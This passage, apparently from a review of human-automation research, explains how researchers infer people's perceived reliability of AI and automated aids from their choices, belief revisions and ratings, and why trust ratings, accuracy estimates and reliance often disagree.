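Berger and colleagues also apply signal detection theory to these choices, counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% give a difference in z values of about 0.4, where 0 would mean people couldn't tell right advice from wrong. The criterion is about 0.6, which indicates a strong tendency to reject advice of either kind.

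Researchers calculate "over-reliance" in several ways, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. All of these describe the operator who gave in on 30% of disagreements:

| What counts as over-reliance | Operator's rate |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 102 of 200 (51%) |
| Giving up a right answer, out of disagreements where the aid was wrong | 42 of 140 (30%) |
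| Giving up a right answer, out of all disagreements | 42 of 380 (11%) |
| Giving up a right answer, out of all initial right answers | 42 of 700 (6%) |

The 1.7% in *AI, Take the Wheel* is a rate of the last kind, while the 80% from Berger and colleagues implies a 20% rate of the second kind. Much of the gap between 1.7% and 20% may come from the choice of denominator.

None of these rates measures what people believe about the aid. Suppose the operator knows that the aid is right 80% of the time and must decide from the averages alone. The best policy is to switch in every disagreement, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0%, the worst possible score. An operator who wrongly thinks the aid is right only 60% of the time should never switch, and would get the best possible score, 100%.

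When an aid is usually right, people can improve their overall score just by following it more, without getting better at judging when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the experiment found no sign that explanations affected people's response to right advice differently from their response to wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

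Guo and colleagues instead compare people's decisions with the best ones they could have made with the information they had. Suppose the operator feels sure on 100 of the 380 disagreements and is right on 80 of those, but on only 60 of the other 280. The best policy is to override the aid when sure and follow it otherwise, which gives 860 correct decisions in 1,000. The operator, who followed the aid on a random 114 of the disagreements, made 730 correct decisions.

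Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two parts. If the operator had still switched only 114 times, but always when unsure, about 765 decisions would have been correct. Following the aid too rarely therefore lost about 95 correct decisions (860 minus 765), and following it on the wrong ships lost about 35 (765 minus 730). Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment with law school admission questions and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had thought. But this did little harm, and most of the participants' loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

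This method shows how much a person loses by following an aid too rarely, but not whether the cause is a low opinion of the aid or a high opinion of their own answers.

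## Recovering a belief from choices

To infer a belief from behavior, a researcher assumes a rule for how the person chooses, then calculates how accurate the person would have to believe the aid is for that rule to produce their choices. This percentage is the aid's *behavior-inferred reliability*. Researchers can obtain it without asking the person for an estimate, but it is only as accurate as the assumed rule.

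### The switch point

Under the simple rule, an operator overrides the aid when their confidence in their own answer is higher than the accuracy they attribute to the aid. Suppose an operator labels each ship and reports their confidence before seeing the aid's label. When the two labels disagree, the operator follows the aid if less than 75% sure and overrides it if more than 75% sure. This operator's *switch point* is 75%, so under the rule they must believe the aid is right 75% of the time.

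People rarely switch at one exact level of confidence. An operator might follow the aid in 90% of disagreements when 55% sure of their own answer, in half of them when 75% sure and in 10% when 95% sure. The researcher then fits a curve to the choices and takes the confidence at which it crosses 50% as the switching point. The curve's steepness shows how consistently the operator chooses.

Only disagreements between the person and the aid are informative, and mostly those near the switch point. If a veteran is always at least 85% sure and always overrides the aid, the researcher learns only that the veteran puts its accuracy below 85%. If the aid is not equally accurate in both states, the switch point gives a label's likelihood ratio instead of the aid's accuracy, and the researcher has to find a separate switch point for each label. A switch point of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the label's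 ratio is 3.

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, used a model of this kind, in which a person rejects the AI's recommendation whenever their own confidence exceeds an internal threshold. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, tested it on people's decisions about loans, diabetes and incomes. It predicted 60%, 63% and 74% of the decisions, compared with 63%, 77% and 81% for their more elaborate model. The threshold model was at a disadvantage because it does not include the AI's confidence on each case, which people could see in these experiments.

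### Working back from a revised belief

A choice shows only which side of the switch point a person was on. If the person reports a probability before and after seeing the label, a single case is enough to calculate a likelihood ratio:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the label / odds before it,

with both odds taken in favor of the state that the label names. A doorman who is 80% sure that a customer is over 21, and 50% sure after an "under 21" label, has gone from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 1 that the customer is under 21. He has treated the label as having a ratio of 4. If he thinks that the aid is equally accurate in both states, this corresponds to an accuracy of 80%.

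Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a given ratio adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. A label should therefore change a person's log odds by the same amount whatever they believed beforehand. The change in percentage points depends on the starting belief. An "under 21" label with a ratio of 4 should lower the doorman's belief that someone is 21 or over from 95% to 83%, from 80% to 50%, or from 50% to 20%. Researchers can test whether people revise their beliefs this way.

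### 60,252 pairs of beliefs

Kovach and colleagues collected suitable data in their face-age experiment, with 377 participants in the United States. For each of 160 faces, participants used a slider with no starting position to report the probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their answer. The researchers removed 68 rounds in which participants ran out of time, leaving 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

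The binarized scoring rule set each person's chance of a $6 bonus based on one randomly chosen report, from either before or after the advice. Danz and colleagues had found that telling people the details of the rule encourages false reports, so the researchers told participants only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, and offered the details afterwards.

The researchers told 188 participants that the aid was right about 76% of the time, that it did better than most people and that it used only the photograph. They also showed more specific accuracy figures with each recommendation. The main text describes these figures as the aid's accuracy for people over and under 21, but a screenshot in the appendix shows how often each label was right. The other 189 participants received no information about the aid's accuracy.

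At the end, everyone estimated how often the aid had been right. The informed group had read that the figure was 76%, but their average estimate was 68.2%, close to the uninformed group's 67.0%. The information had more effect on estimates for particular labels. For "over 21" labels, which were right 73% of the time, the average estimates were 70.9% with the information and 65.1% without it. For "under 21" labels, which were right 80% of the time, the averages were 62.2% and 58.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

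The two groups revised their beliefs similarly, and each left 78.6% of them unchanged. This is only weak evidence that beliefs about accuracy don't matter, because the information had hardly changed the overall accuracy estimates. But the difference for "over 21" labels should have been visible in the revisions. If a Bayesian is 45% sure that someone is over 21, raising the label's accuracy from 65% to 71% should raise the revised belief by about six points.

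The next table applies the inversion to the averages for both groups combined. Kovach and colleagues do not report the last two columns, which are calculated from those averages. The accuracy column assumes an aid that is equally accurate in both states. Beliefs just below and just above 50% moved by about 8 points, and the middle rows use 45% and 55% to represent them.

| Belief in "over 21" before | Label | Belief in "over 21" after | Implied likelihood ratio | Implied accuracy |
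|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 18 | 95% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 1.4 | 58% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 12 | 92% |

People who were almost certain revised their beliefs as though a contrary label came from an excellent aid, while people who were unsure revised theirs as though it came from an aid barely better than chance. The average estimate of about 68% falls between these two accuracies and is not close to either. A Bayesian with one fixed belief about the aid would produce the same implied accuracy in every row.

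Group averages can mislead because it's possible that nobody revised their belief by the average amount. Suppose that 60% of the people in the top row stayed at 2.5% and the rest moved to 76%. The average would still be about 32%, but those who stayed would have treated the label as worthless and those who moved would have treated it as 99% accurate. The calculation is also very sensitive to small differences in reported beliefs near the ends of the scale. If the belief before the label was 5% instead of 2.5%, the accuracy implied by the 32% average falls from 95% to 90%. If someone reports 0% before seeing the label, no finite likelihood ratio can explain any increase.

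A defender of Bayes' rule could also question the assumption that the person holds one fixed belief. The correct ratio can change with what the person has seen, as it did for the doorman's bearded customers. But Kovach and colleagues show that if the ratio can vary freely from one face to the next, Bayes' rule is compatible with any revision that starts and ends strictly between 0% and 100%. A researcher who allows this can always calculate a ratio, but can no longer use the data to show that Bayes' rule is wrong.

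### Other rules for revising beliefs

Kovach and colleagues compared three alternatives to standard Bayesian updating. One, a weighted version of Bayes' rule, raises the label's ratio and the person's earlier odds to separate powers, so that either can count for more or less than it should. It also allows for a general lean towards one answer. The estimated powers were 0.51 for the label and 0.78 for the earlier odds, so people gave too little weight to both, especially the label.

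In the *Contraction Rule*, each label stands for a particular probability, and the person moves a fixed fraction of the way towards it. The estimates were 85% for an "over 21" label, with people moving 30% of the way, and 14% for an "under 21" label, with people moving 23% of the way.

In *weighted inertial updating*, the label sets a limit on what the person can reasonably believe. For example, someone might take "More likely Over 21" to mean a probability of at least 68%. They would keep their answer if they were already 80% sure, but move part of the way to 68% if they were 40% sure. In the version that fitted best, the limits were 68% for "over 21" and 41% for "under 21", and people moved 41% of the way to the limit.

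These parameters give the following predictions for the four averages:

| Belief before, and label | Belief reported after | Bayes' rule with the aid's actual ratios | Weighted Bayes' rule | Contraction Rule | Inertial updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, "over 21" | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45%, "over 21" | 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| 55%, "under 21" | 47% | 23% | 40% | 46% | 49% |
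| 97.6%, "under 21" | 78% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 74% |

Across all the data, the weighted version of Bayes' rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in revised beliefs, the Contraction Rule 91% and this version of inertial updating 95%. Only inertial updating explains why people so often left a belief unchanged when the aid agreed with it. On average, an "over 21" label had almost no effect on people who were more than 62% sure that the person was over 21. Under Bayes' rule, the label should have raised a belief of 62% to 82%.

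If people use a rule like inertial updating, it is unclear which of its parameters, if any, represents the aid's perceived reliability. The limits correspond to accuracies of 68% for "over 21" labels and 59% for "under 21" labels, close to people's average estimates of about 68% and 60%. But people who gave higher estimates of the aid's overall accuracy did not have noticeably stricter limits. Instead, they moved a larger fraction of the distance towards them, about 3 percentage points more for an estimate 10 points higher. The fraction was also about 3 points smaller for people who were 10 points more confident in their own judgment, so it reflects both a person's opinion of the aid and their opinion of themselves.

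People may also misjudge how much a piece of evidence should count, even when they know how reliable it is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) models people as treating weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker. Someone who knows that an aid is 95% accurate might revise their beliefs as though it were 90% accurate, and the inversion would return 90%. This distortion can't explain the gap between 58% and 95% in the face experiment, though, because the label was equally strong whatever people believed beforehand.

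### People who do not revise

In the face experiment, 32 of the 377 people never changed a belief. Taken literally, the inversion gives them a likelihood ratio of 1, which implies they thought the aid was no better than chance. Yet their average estimate of the aid's accuracy was 62%, not clearly different from the 68% among everyone else. An average over the whole group therefore combines people who used the label with people who didn't.

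People also seem to follow different rules. Kovach and colleagues compared inertial updating with the weighted Bayes' rule for each person, and found that the inertial model predicted better for 62% of people and the Bayesian one for 38%. The inversion may be a reasonable approximation for some of that 38%, but a researcher needs many cases from each person to identify them.

People also often leave their estimates of the aid's accuracy unchanged. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, people estimated how likely it was to be right in the future. In 67% of cases, the estimate was exactly the same as before.

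People revised their estimates about half as much as a Bayesian benchmark implies (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would match the benchmark). Among the estimates that changed, the slope was 0.95. This shows that learning can look weak on average when many answers stay the same and a few change a lot. It doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention, because leaving out the unchanged answers selects cases where people had a large revision to report.

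Biswas and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer may come from a fixed belief, rounding, a change too small to seem worth reporting, or inattention. These causes are hard to distinguish with statistical models when there are only ten answers per task. In simulations of people who never changed their answer, the researchers' procedure selected the correct model only 60% of the time.

### Inferring reliance without an initial answer

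The methods described so far require people to report a belief or an answer before seeing the advice. Many real aids display their recommendation together with the case, so there is no initial answer to record. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed a model that estimates what a person would have answered alone, and uses that to estimate how often they switched.

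In their experiment, 60 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, clocks and trucks. They had the aid's advice on 192 of the 256 images and worked alone on the rest. The model estimates each person's *ability* from the images they sorted alone. It can also estimate each image's *difficulty*, because different people sorted different images alone. Another parameter describes how sharply an image separates able people from less able ones. Together, these parameters give the probability that a person would sort an image correctly without the aid.

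People also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The model estimates from the unaided images how each person uses these ratings and how closely the ratings track their chance of being right. It can then infer how confident the person would have been in their own answer on an image they saw with advice.

The *switching parameter* is the probability that a person adopts the aid's answer when their own would have been different. Suppose people would get 60% of a set of images right on their own, and the aid gives the correct answer on all of them. If they get 80% right with the aid, they must have switched on half of the 40% they would have got wrong. The model estimates the parameter separately for different levels of the person's confidence, the aid's confidence and the aid's overall accuracy.

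The estimated switching rates were higher when people were less confident, when the aid was more confident and when the aid was more accurate overall. To check these estimates, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second experiment with 75 people who did give an initial answer, so the researchers could count the switches. The observed rates followed the same patterns but differed somewhat in size. People in both experiments learned the correct answer after every image, which helped them judge the aid. The model doesn't describe how their willingness to switch changed over time.

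The model also treats a person's wrong answers as equally likely to fall in any of the 15 incorrect categories. If a blurred dog looks like a cat to both the person and the aid, the person may enter "cat" without taking the aid's advice. The model would count some of these matches as switches and overestimate reliance on the aid when the aid is wrong.

To infer perceived reliability from switching, a researcher would still have to convert confidence ratings such as "medium" to percentages, then find the confidence at which the person switches half the time.

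### Several explanations for the same overrides

Suppose that an operator and an aid disagree about a set of ships on which the operator's own evidence justifies being 75% sure. The operator overrides the aid on half of them. The simple rule implies that the operator thinks the aid is right 75% of the time, but other explanations imply different beliefs:

| What lies behind the overrides | Accuracy the operator attributes to the aid |
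|---|---|
| The operator feels 75% sure and follows the simple rule | 75% |
| The operator is overconfident and feels 90% sure | 90% |
| The operator feels 75% sure, but expects twice as much blame for a mistake made by following the aid | 86% |
| The operator feels 75% sure, but expects twice as much blame for a mistake made by overriding the aid | 60% |
| The operator overlooks the label half the time and follows it otherwise | Anything above 75% |

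Blame affects an operator's choices by making some errors worse than others. An operator who thinks the aid is right 60% of the time puts the odds that it is right at 1.5 to 1. If a mistaken override is twice as bad as a mistake made by following the aid, those odds are doubled, and the operator needs odds of 3 to 1 in favor of their own answer, or 75% confidence, before overriding is worthwhile. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyzes penalties of this kind. In its main model, an error is worse if the person went against a recommendation. In another version, any deviation carries a penalty, even if the person turns out to be right. Both penalties change how much evidence a person needs before overriding, without changing what they believe.

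Economists call this an *identification problem*, because different combinations of beliefs and motives predict the same data. More data of the same kind don't solve it. Data on a thousand more ships would make the estimated override rate more precise, but each row of the table would still be consistent with it.

*Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) shows the difficulty with an experiment that varied the penalty for errors. In it, 404 people predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. An AI gave them recommendations along with its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its accuracy. Participants earned 10 points for a correct prediction and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

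Within each group, the penalty for a wrong answer was the same whether people had followed the AI or overridden it, so the best choice was always the answer more likely to be right. But when Wang and colleagues fitted a model to the choices, the estimated belief that the AI was correct was lower in the high-penalty group. One of the model's parameters describes how people distort probabilities. With the estimates for the two groups, a combined probability of 70% that the AI is right would count as 84% with the low penalty and 63% with the high one.

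People may really have become more doubtful when more was at stake. They may also have wanted to take responsibility for a high-stakes decision themselves, a motive the model could only partly separate from doubt. The model's formula may have contributed too. A right answer was worth 15 points more than a wrong one in one group and 30 more in the other, so the formula predicts more consistent choices in the second group unless another parameter offsets this. When the probabilities are near 50%, less extreme beliefs and lower sensitivity to points have almost the same effect on the predicted choices.

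Lu and colleagues modeled decisions from the same loan experiment differently. Their model averages the AI's stated confidence, unadjusted, with the person's own. It then divides decision-making into types that differ in how bad a wrong answer seems and how strongly people respond to differences in expected payoff. The loan data gave three types, with shares of 29%, 38% and 33%, and people responded more strongly in the types where errors seemed worse. This model therefore explains variation by motives and consistency where Wang and colleagues' model could explain it by distorted beliefs about the AI.

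Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, model a person as moving between three hidden states of trust instead of weighing costs and benefits. The current state affects how likely the person is to accept the next recommendation. On data from 245 people who judged other people's incomes, this model predicted choices better than one in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record and compare payoffs. The researchers inferred the hidden states from decisions to accept or reject recommendations and named them "trust", so the better predictions don't prove that trust caused those decisions.

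### Experiments that separate the explanations

Asking for a confidence rating before the label appears rules out the second row of the table, if people report the confidence they act on. Researchers could also change self-confidence directly by telling some operators how accurate they were in an earlier round without the aid. If overconfidence caused the overrides, these operators should override less, even though they have learned nothing about the aid. Feedback during the aided round would be less suitable because, with only two possible answers, operators who learn that they were wrong to disagree with the aid also learn that the aid was right.

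To study blame, researchers can vary who sees the decisions. Suppose an operator's switch point is 75% when a supervisor reviews every override and 60% when the decisions are anonymous. The aid and the ships are the same, so the difference most likely reflects expected blame, and 60% is the better estimate of the belief. Researchers can also deduct extra points for mistaken overrides but not for mistakes made by following the aid. If this doubles the penalty for a mistaken override, the simple rule predicts that a switch point of 60% will rise to 75%. If it doesn't, the operator isn't weighing penalties as the rule assumes.

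Inattention is easiest to detect on cases where people have no evidence of their own, such as a blank image. If an operator who thinks the aid is better than chance follows it on only 80% of blank images, they may have overlooked some of the aid's labels, or they may be probability matching. Requiring them to type the aid's answer before deciding should remove most of the oversights but not the matching.

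Researchers can also vary the aid's accuracy and show people the results. If behavior depends on perceived reliability, the switch point should be higher for an aid that people have seen succeed 90% of the time than for one they have seen succeed 70%. Tejeda and colleagues found higher switching rates with more accurate aids, which fits this prediction. If the switch point doesn't change, asking people to estimate the aid's accuracy as a percentage would show whether they noticed the difference.

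Researchers can also offer a choice that doesn't involve the person's own judgment, which removes the influence of self-confidence and blame for an override. The person chooses between a prize if the aid's next answer is right and the same prize with a stated probability. Someone who bets on the aid over a 70% chance but not over an 80% chance believes its accuracy is between those figures. Kovach and colleagues considered standard methods that use such choices less practical for their experiment, which needed two beliefs about each of 160 faces, but a researcher who wants one figure for each label needs far fewer choices. Like a percentage estimate given in advance, however, such a bet reflects only an average over the cases the person expects.

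## How far the measures disagree, and why

Trust ratings, percentage estimates and behavior often disagree. In the face-age experiment, for example, people's estimates disagreed with their revised beliefs. How much the measures disagree depends partly on whether researchers compare different people using the same aid or track the same people as the aid changes.

### Trust ratings and behavior

Patton collected 25 correlations between trust ratings and dependence from ten published papers. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton and Wickens also conclude from their review that people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more.

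The average is less precise than it looks. Many of the correlations come from the same people, and one sample of 98 appears four times in the list. Weighting each correlation by sample size gives one 2020 paper about half the total weight. Another paper gave a figure only for the correlation that was statistically significant, which may raise the average slightly. The 0.71 comes from six people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. The same paper reports a correlation of −0.16 from a group of six.

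Patton found a somewhat closer link between trust and *monitoring*, meaning how much people look at the automation to check on it. The average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust, but the correlation comes from two papers with 41 people in total.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a higher correlation between trust and use, 0.425. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true. For each claim, people chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, and they rated their trust at the end. However, people who declined the verdict only had to ask for more research, whereas someone who overrides an aid has to commit to a different answer.

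The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in all three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These could combine into the positive overall correlation of 0.425 only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and agreement, and the researchers found no such differences. The negative figures may instead describe how trust relates to people's use of the underlying evidence, for which the overall correlation was −0.29. In that case, the 0.425 could still be correct.

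Groups with similar trust ratings can also behave very differently. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners and novices gave trust ratings that didn't clearly differ, but the certified screeners complied with the aid and relied on it much more than the novices did. Trust was significantly correlated with compliance only among the novices. The analysis of behavior covered only 12 certified screeners and 15 novices, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation among the certified screeners.

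Trust and dependence move together more consistently when the aid itself changes. Patton reviewed six papers on experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and both measures tended to rise with it. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. The ratio depends on how one converts ratings and rates of use to a common scale, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted a more reliable aid more and accepted its correct advice more often, but were no better or worse at rejecting its wrong advice.

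### Percentage estimates and behavior

In the first ship experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, one group's aid improved from 60% to 75% accuracy. This group's acceptance of advice followed the aid's actual reliability more closely than their estimates of it did.

An acceptance rate can rise without any change in belief, because a better aid more often gives the answer that the person has already chosen. The students' behavior therefore may not reveal a more accurate belief than they could put into numbers. Suppose a student classifies 70% of ships correctly alone and switches to the aid's answer in 30% of disagreements. There are six types of ship, and the student's errors and the aid's are independent and evenly spread over the wrong types. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, the two agree on 44% of ships, and the student's final answers match the aid's on 61%. If the aid improves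 to 75% but the student's belief about it and switching rate stay the same, the two agree on 54% of ships, and the final answers match on 68%.

The students' acceptance also depended on how they rated the aid relative to themselves. Patton found a similar pattern in experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, where people used the automation more when their rated trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

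### Three measures from the same people

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, with more than 800 people in total, that collected trust ratings, percentage estimates and decisions. In one, people judged the amount of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans after seeing a recommendation from a source described as an AI, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Half the people saw the source make one obvious mistake.

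The mistake lowered all three measures, which were agreement with the recommendations, estimated reliability and trust in the source. But the estimates were too low overall. The source was right on 90% or 100% of the scans, depending on the group, but the average estimate was 77%.

In an experiment about loans, people gave the source of the recommendations an average trust rating of 85 when it was described as a human, 76 when it was described as an AI and 78 when it was described as a decision support system. The description made no detectable difference to their estimates of reliability or to how far they departed from the recommendations. A researcher who had only the trust ratings might have wrongly concluded that people thought the human was right more often.

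How an aid is described can also affect estimates of its reliability. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues compared an AI, a human expert and a human novice in another simulated X-ray task. The expert received the highest trust ratings and reliability estimates, and the novice the lowest. All participants worked with perfect support, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust ratings, reliability estimates and behavioral measures all fell when the failures began and recovered when they stopped.

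*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) also measured all three. In it, 120 people drove a simulated farm vehicle with an alarm that warned of obstacles. They could press the space bar to look outside and check for obstacles themselves, but they also had a tracking task that needed constant attention. The alarm system was right 95.4% of the time. Its errors were mostly false alarms for half the people and mostly misses for the other half. Afterwards, people rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the system's reliability as a percentage.

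The correlation between trust ratings and estimates was 0.54, so the two shared about 29% of their variation. This correlation is much stronger than the average one between trust and dependence, but far too weak for ratings or estimates to replace each other.

The type of error affected trust and behavior but had no detectable effect on percentage estimates. People whose system gave false alarms trusted it more than people whose system missed obstacles did. They checked more often during alarms and less often during silence, and less often overall because the system was silent most of the time. The two systems were equally accurate overall, so there was no reason for the estimates to differ. But a driver deciding whether to look up needs to know how often the system is right when it is silent, which differed between the two systems.

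The measures also disagreed about age differences. Older adults gave higher trust ratings and higher estimates of the system's reliability than younger adults, but they checked more during alarms. A researcher who looked only at behavior during alarms might conclude that older adults had a lower opinion of the system.

### An advisor that was always wrong

The aids in those experiments were right most of the time. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that included much worse advisors. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and reported their confidence in each answer. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer.

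The first four conversations were about questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all four, two or none of them. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence. This time the chatbot always disagreed with the student, and its answer was right for about half of the students. The "always wrong" chatbot was therefore as likely as the others to be right in the fifth conversation, after being wrong in the first four.

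The second experiment had 128 students and gave them no feedback. The table shows how many students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question and how they rated the chatbot afterwards, from 1 to 7. For the *willingness rating*, students said how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation. The researchers label this item "reliable", although it isn't about accuracy. For the *error rating*, students said how often the chatbot said incorrect things.

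| Chatbot's first four answers | Followed on the fifth | Willingness rating | Error rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: all right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| With feedback: half right | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| With feedback: all wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback: all right | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Without feedback: half right | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Without feedback: all wrong | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

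With feedback, students gave the always-wrong chatbot an average of only 2.5 out of 7 for willingness, yet 61% of them had just adopted its answer. Even the students who followed the chatbot rated it below the middle of the scale on average, since they would have averaged only about 3.5 if everyone who refused had given the lowest possible rating. The overall averages therefore can't be explained by a simple split between students who liked the chatbot and followed it and students who disliked it and refused.

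The two ratings also differed from each other. When given feedback, students clearly noticed that the chatbot that was right half the time made more errors than the one that was always right, but they were almost equally willing to follow either.

Much of the gap between the ratings and the choices probably comes from the students' low confidence in their own answers to the fifth question. Their confidence averaged 21% on that question, compared with 91% on the first four. On the fourth question, they adopted the always-wrong chatbot's answer only 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. Their opinion of the chatbot is unlikely to have improved after it made another mistake, but on the fifth question they had much less reason to prefer their own answer.

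Without feedback, the chatbot's accuracy didn't affect the students' final choices. They still rated the always-right chatbot as making fewer errors, though they didn't distinguish between the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students may have been vaguely aware of the errors, but not enough to change what they did. Alternatively, the students' earlier disagreements with the chatbot may have influenced their ratings.

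The third experiment tested feedback more rigorously by randomly assigning 420 students to receive it or not. The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations with feedback, 67% followed a chatbot that had been right before and 21% followed one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many students without feedback gave up an answer they were almost certain of, so low confidence is not the only reason people follow a bad advisor.

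In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either an AI or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Among people advised by the AI, 55% followed it when its record was mixed and 90% when its record was perfect. For human advisors, the share rose only from 45% to 51%, which could be due to chance. People thought that AI and human advisors with perfect records had made errors about equally often, but a perfect record raised the willingness ratings only for the AI. The researchers suggest that human advisors may have gained less credit because they often couldn't explain why their answers were right.

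### Differences between people and changes in one person

Two measures can rise and fall together in every person and still have no positive correlation across people. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer each use a good aid and then a worse one:

| | Trust in the good aid | Use of the good aid | Trust in the worse aid | Use of the worse aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 6 | 50% | 4 | 30% |
| Newcomer | 5 | 90% | 3 | 70% |

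When the aid gets worse, each person's trust falls by two points and their use falls by 20 percentage points. But with any given aid, the veteran trusts it more and uses it less than the other person does. The veteran needs the aid less and may simply give higher ratings.

Differences in skill and in how people use the rating scale could explain why Patton found a low correlation between ratings and behavior across people but consistent changes when experimenters varied reliability. If everyone in a study uses the same aid, their beliefs about its accuracy may be similar. Much of the variation in ratings may then come from how people use the scale, and the variation in behavior may come mostly from differences in skill. In that case, the correlation would be a poor measure of how a change in one person's belief affects what that person does.

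Group averages can also mislead in the other direction. If reliability rises and half the people increase only their trust while the other half increase only their use, both averages rise even though no individual changed on both. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) fitted their learning models to each student separately because averages can misrepresent learning when people learn in different ways. To find out whether trust and use change together, researchers need several measurements of both from each person.

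### Reasons to use an aid that have nothing to do with its accuracy

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from AI and from human experts. The students trusted teaching assistants more but said they used AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The interviews show how someone could consider an AI inaccurate and still use it often, but eight are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of what they did.

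Effort can have a similar effect. Suppose a correct label is worth 10 points, and the operator thinks the aid is right 75% of the time and a careful check would be right 90% of the time. Checking then adds an average of 1.5 points per ship. If the time it takes could earn one point elsewhere, the operator should check every ship. If the operator is busier and that time could earn two points, the operator should accept every label unchecked. The logged behavior would change completely, even though the operator's opinion of the aid stayed the same.

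Some observed behavior fits this account. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant in which operators turned to low-reliability automation when faults made the plant too hard to run by hand. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

Patton's review found no consistent pattern in how workload relates to trust and behavior. In one study, people with a heavier load trusted the automation more and complied with it more, but they relied on it most under the light load. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance, although people looked at the automated task less when they were busy. In a third, busier people both looked at the automated task less and trusted it less. In Patton's own warehouse experiment, making the task harder didn't increase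 use of the automation. It didn't lower people's confidence in themselves either, so they may not have felt that they needed help.

### Timing

Researchers often ask for a rating or an estimate once, at the end of a session, and compare it with behavior over the whole session. Suppose two operators each work with an aid for one hour while it performs well and one hour while it performs badly. When they disagree with the aid, both follow it 90% of the time in the good hour and 40% in the bad hour, an average of 65%. But the operator who had the bad hour last will probably give the aid a much lower rating at the end than the operator who had it first.

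In Sanchez's experiment, people whose alarm system made all its errors in the second half gave it lower trust ratings and reliability estimates than people whose system made the same number of errors in the first half. Asking more often reduces the influence of recent errors but doesn't remove it. The students in the ship study gave each estimate just after learning whether the aid had been right, when the latest result strongly influenced their answer. By the time they decided whether to accept the next recommendation, they had seen another ship and formed their own view of it.

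In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students rated the chatbot after learning whether its fifth answer was right. Their ratings were therefore based partly on evidence they didn't have when they chose whether to follow that answer.

### How much noise can explain

Random error in either measure also lowers the correlation between them. Statisticians call the share of variation in a measure that isn't random error its *reliability*, but "consistency" avoids confusion with the reliability of the aid. If the random errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

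observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of one measure × consistency of the other).

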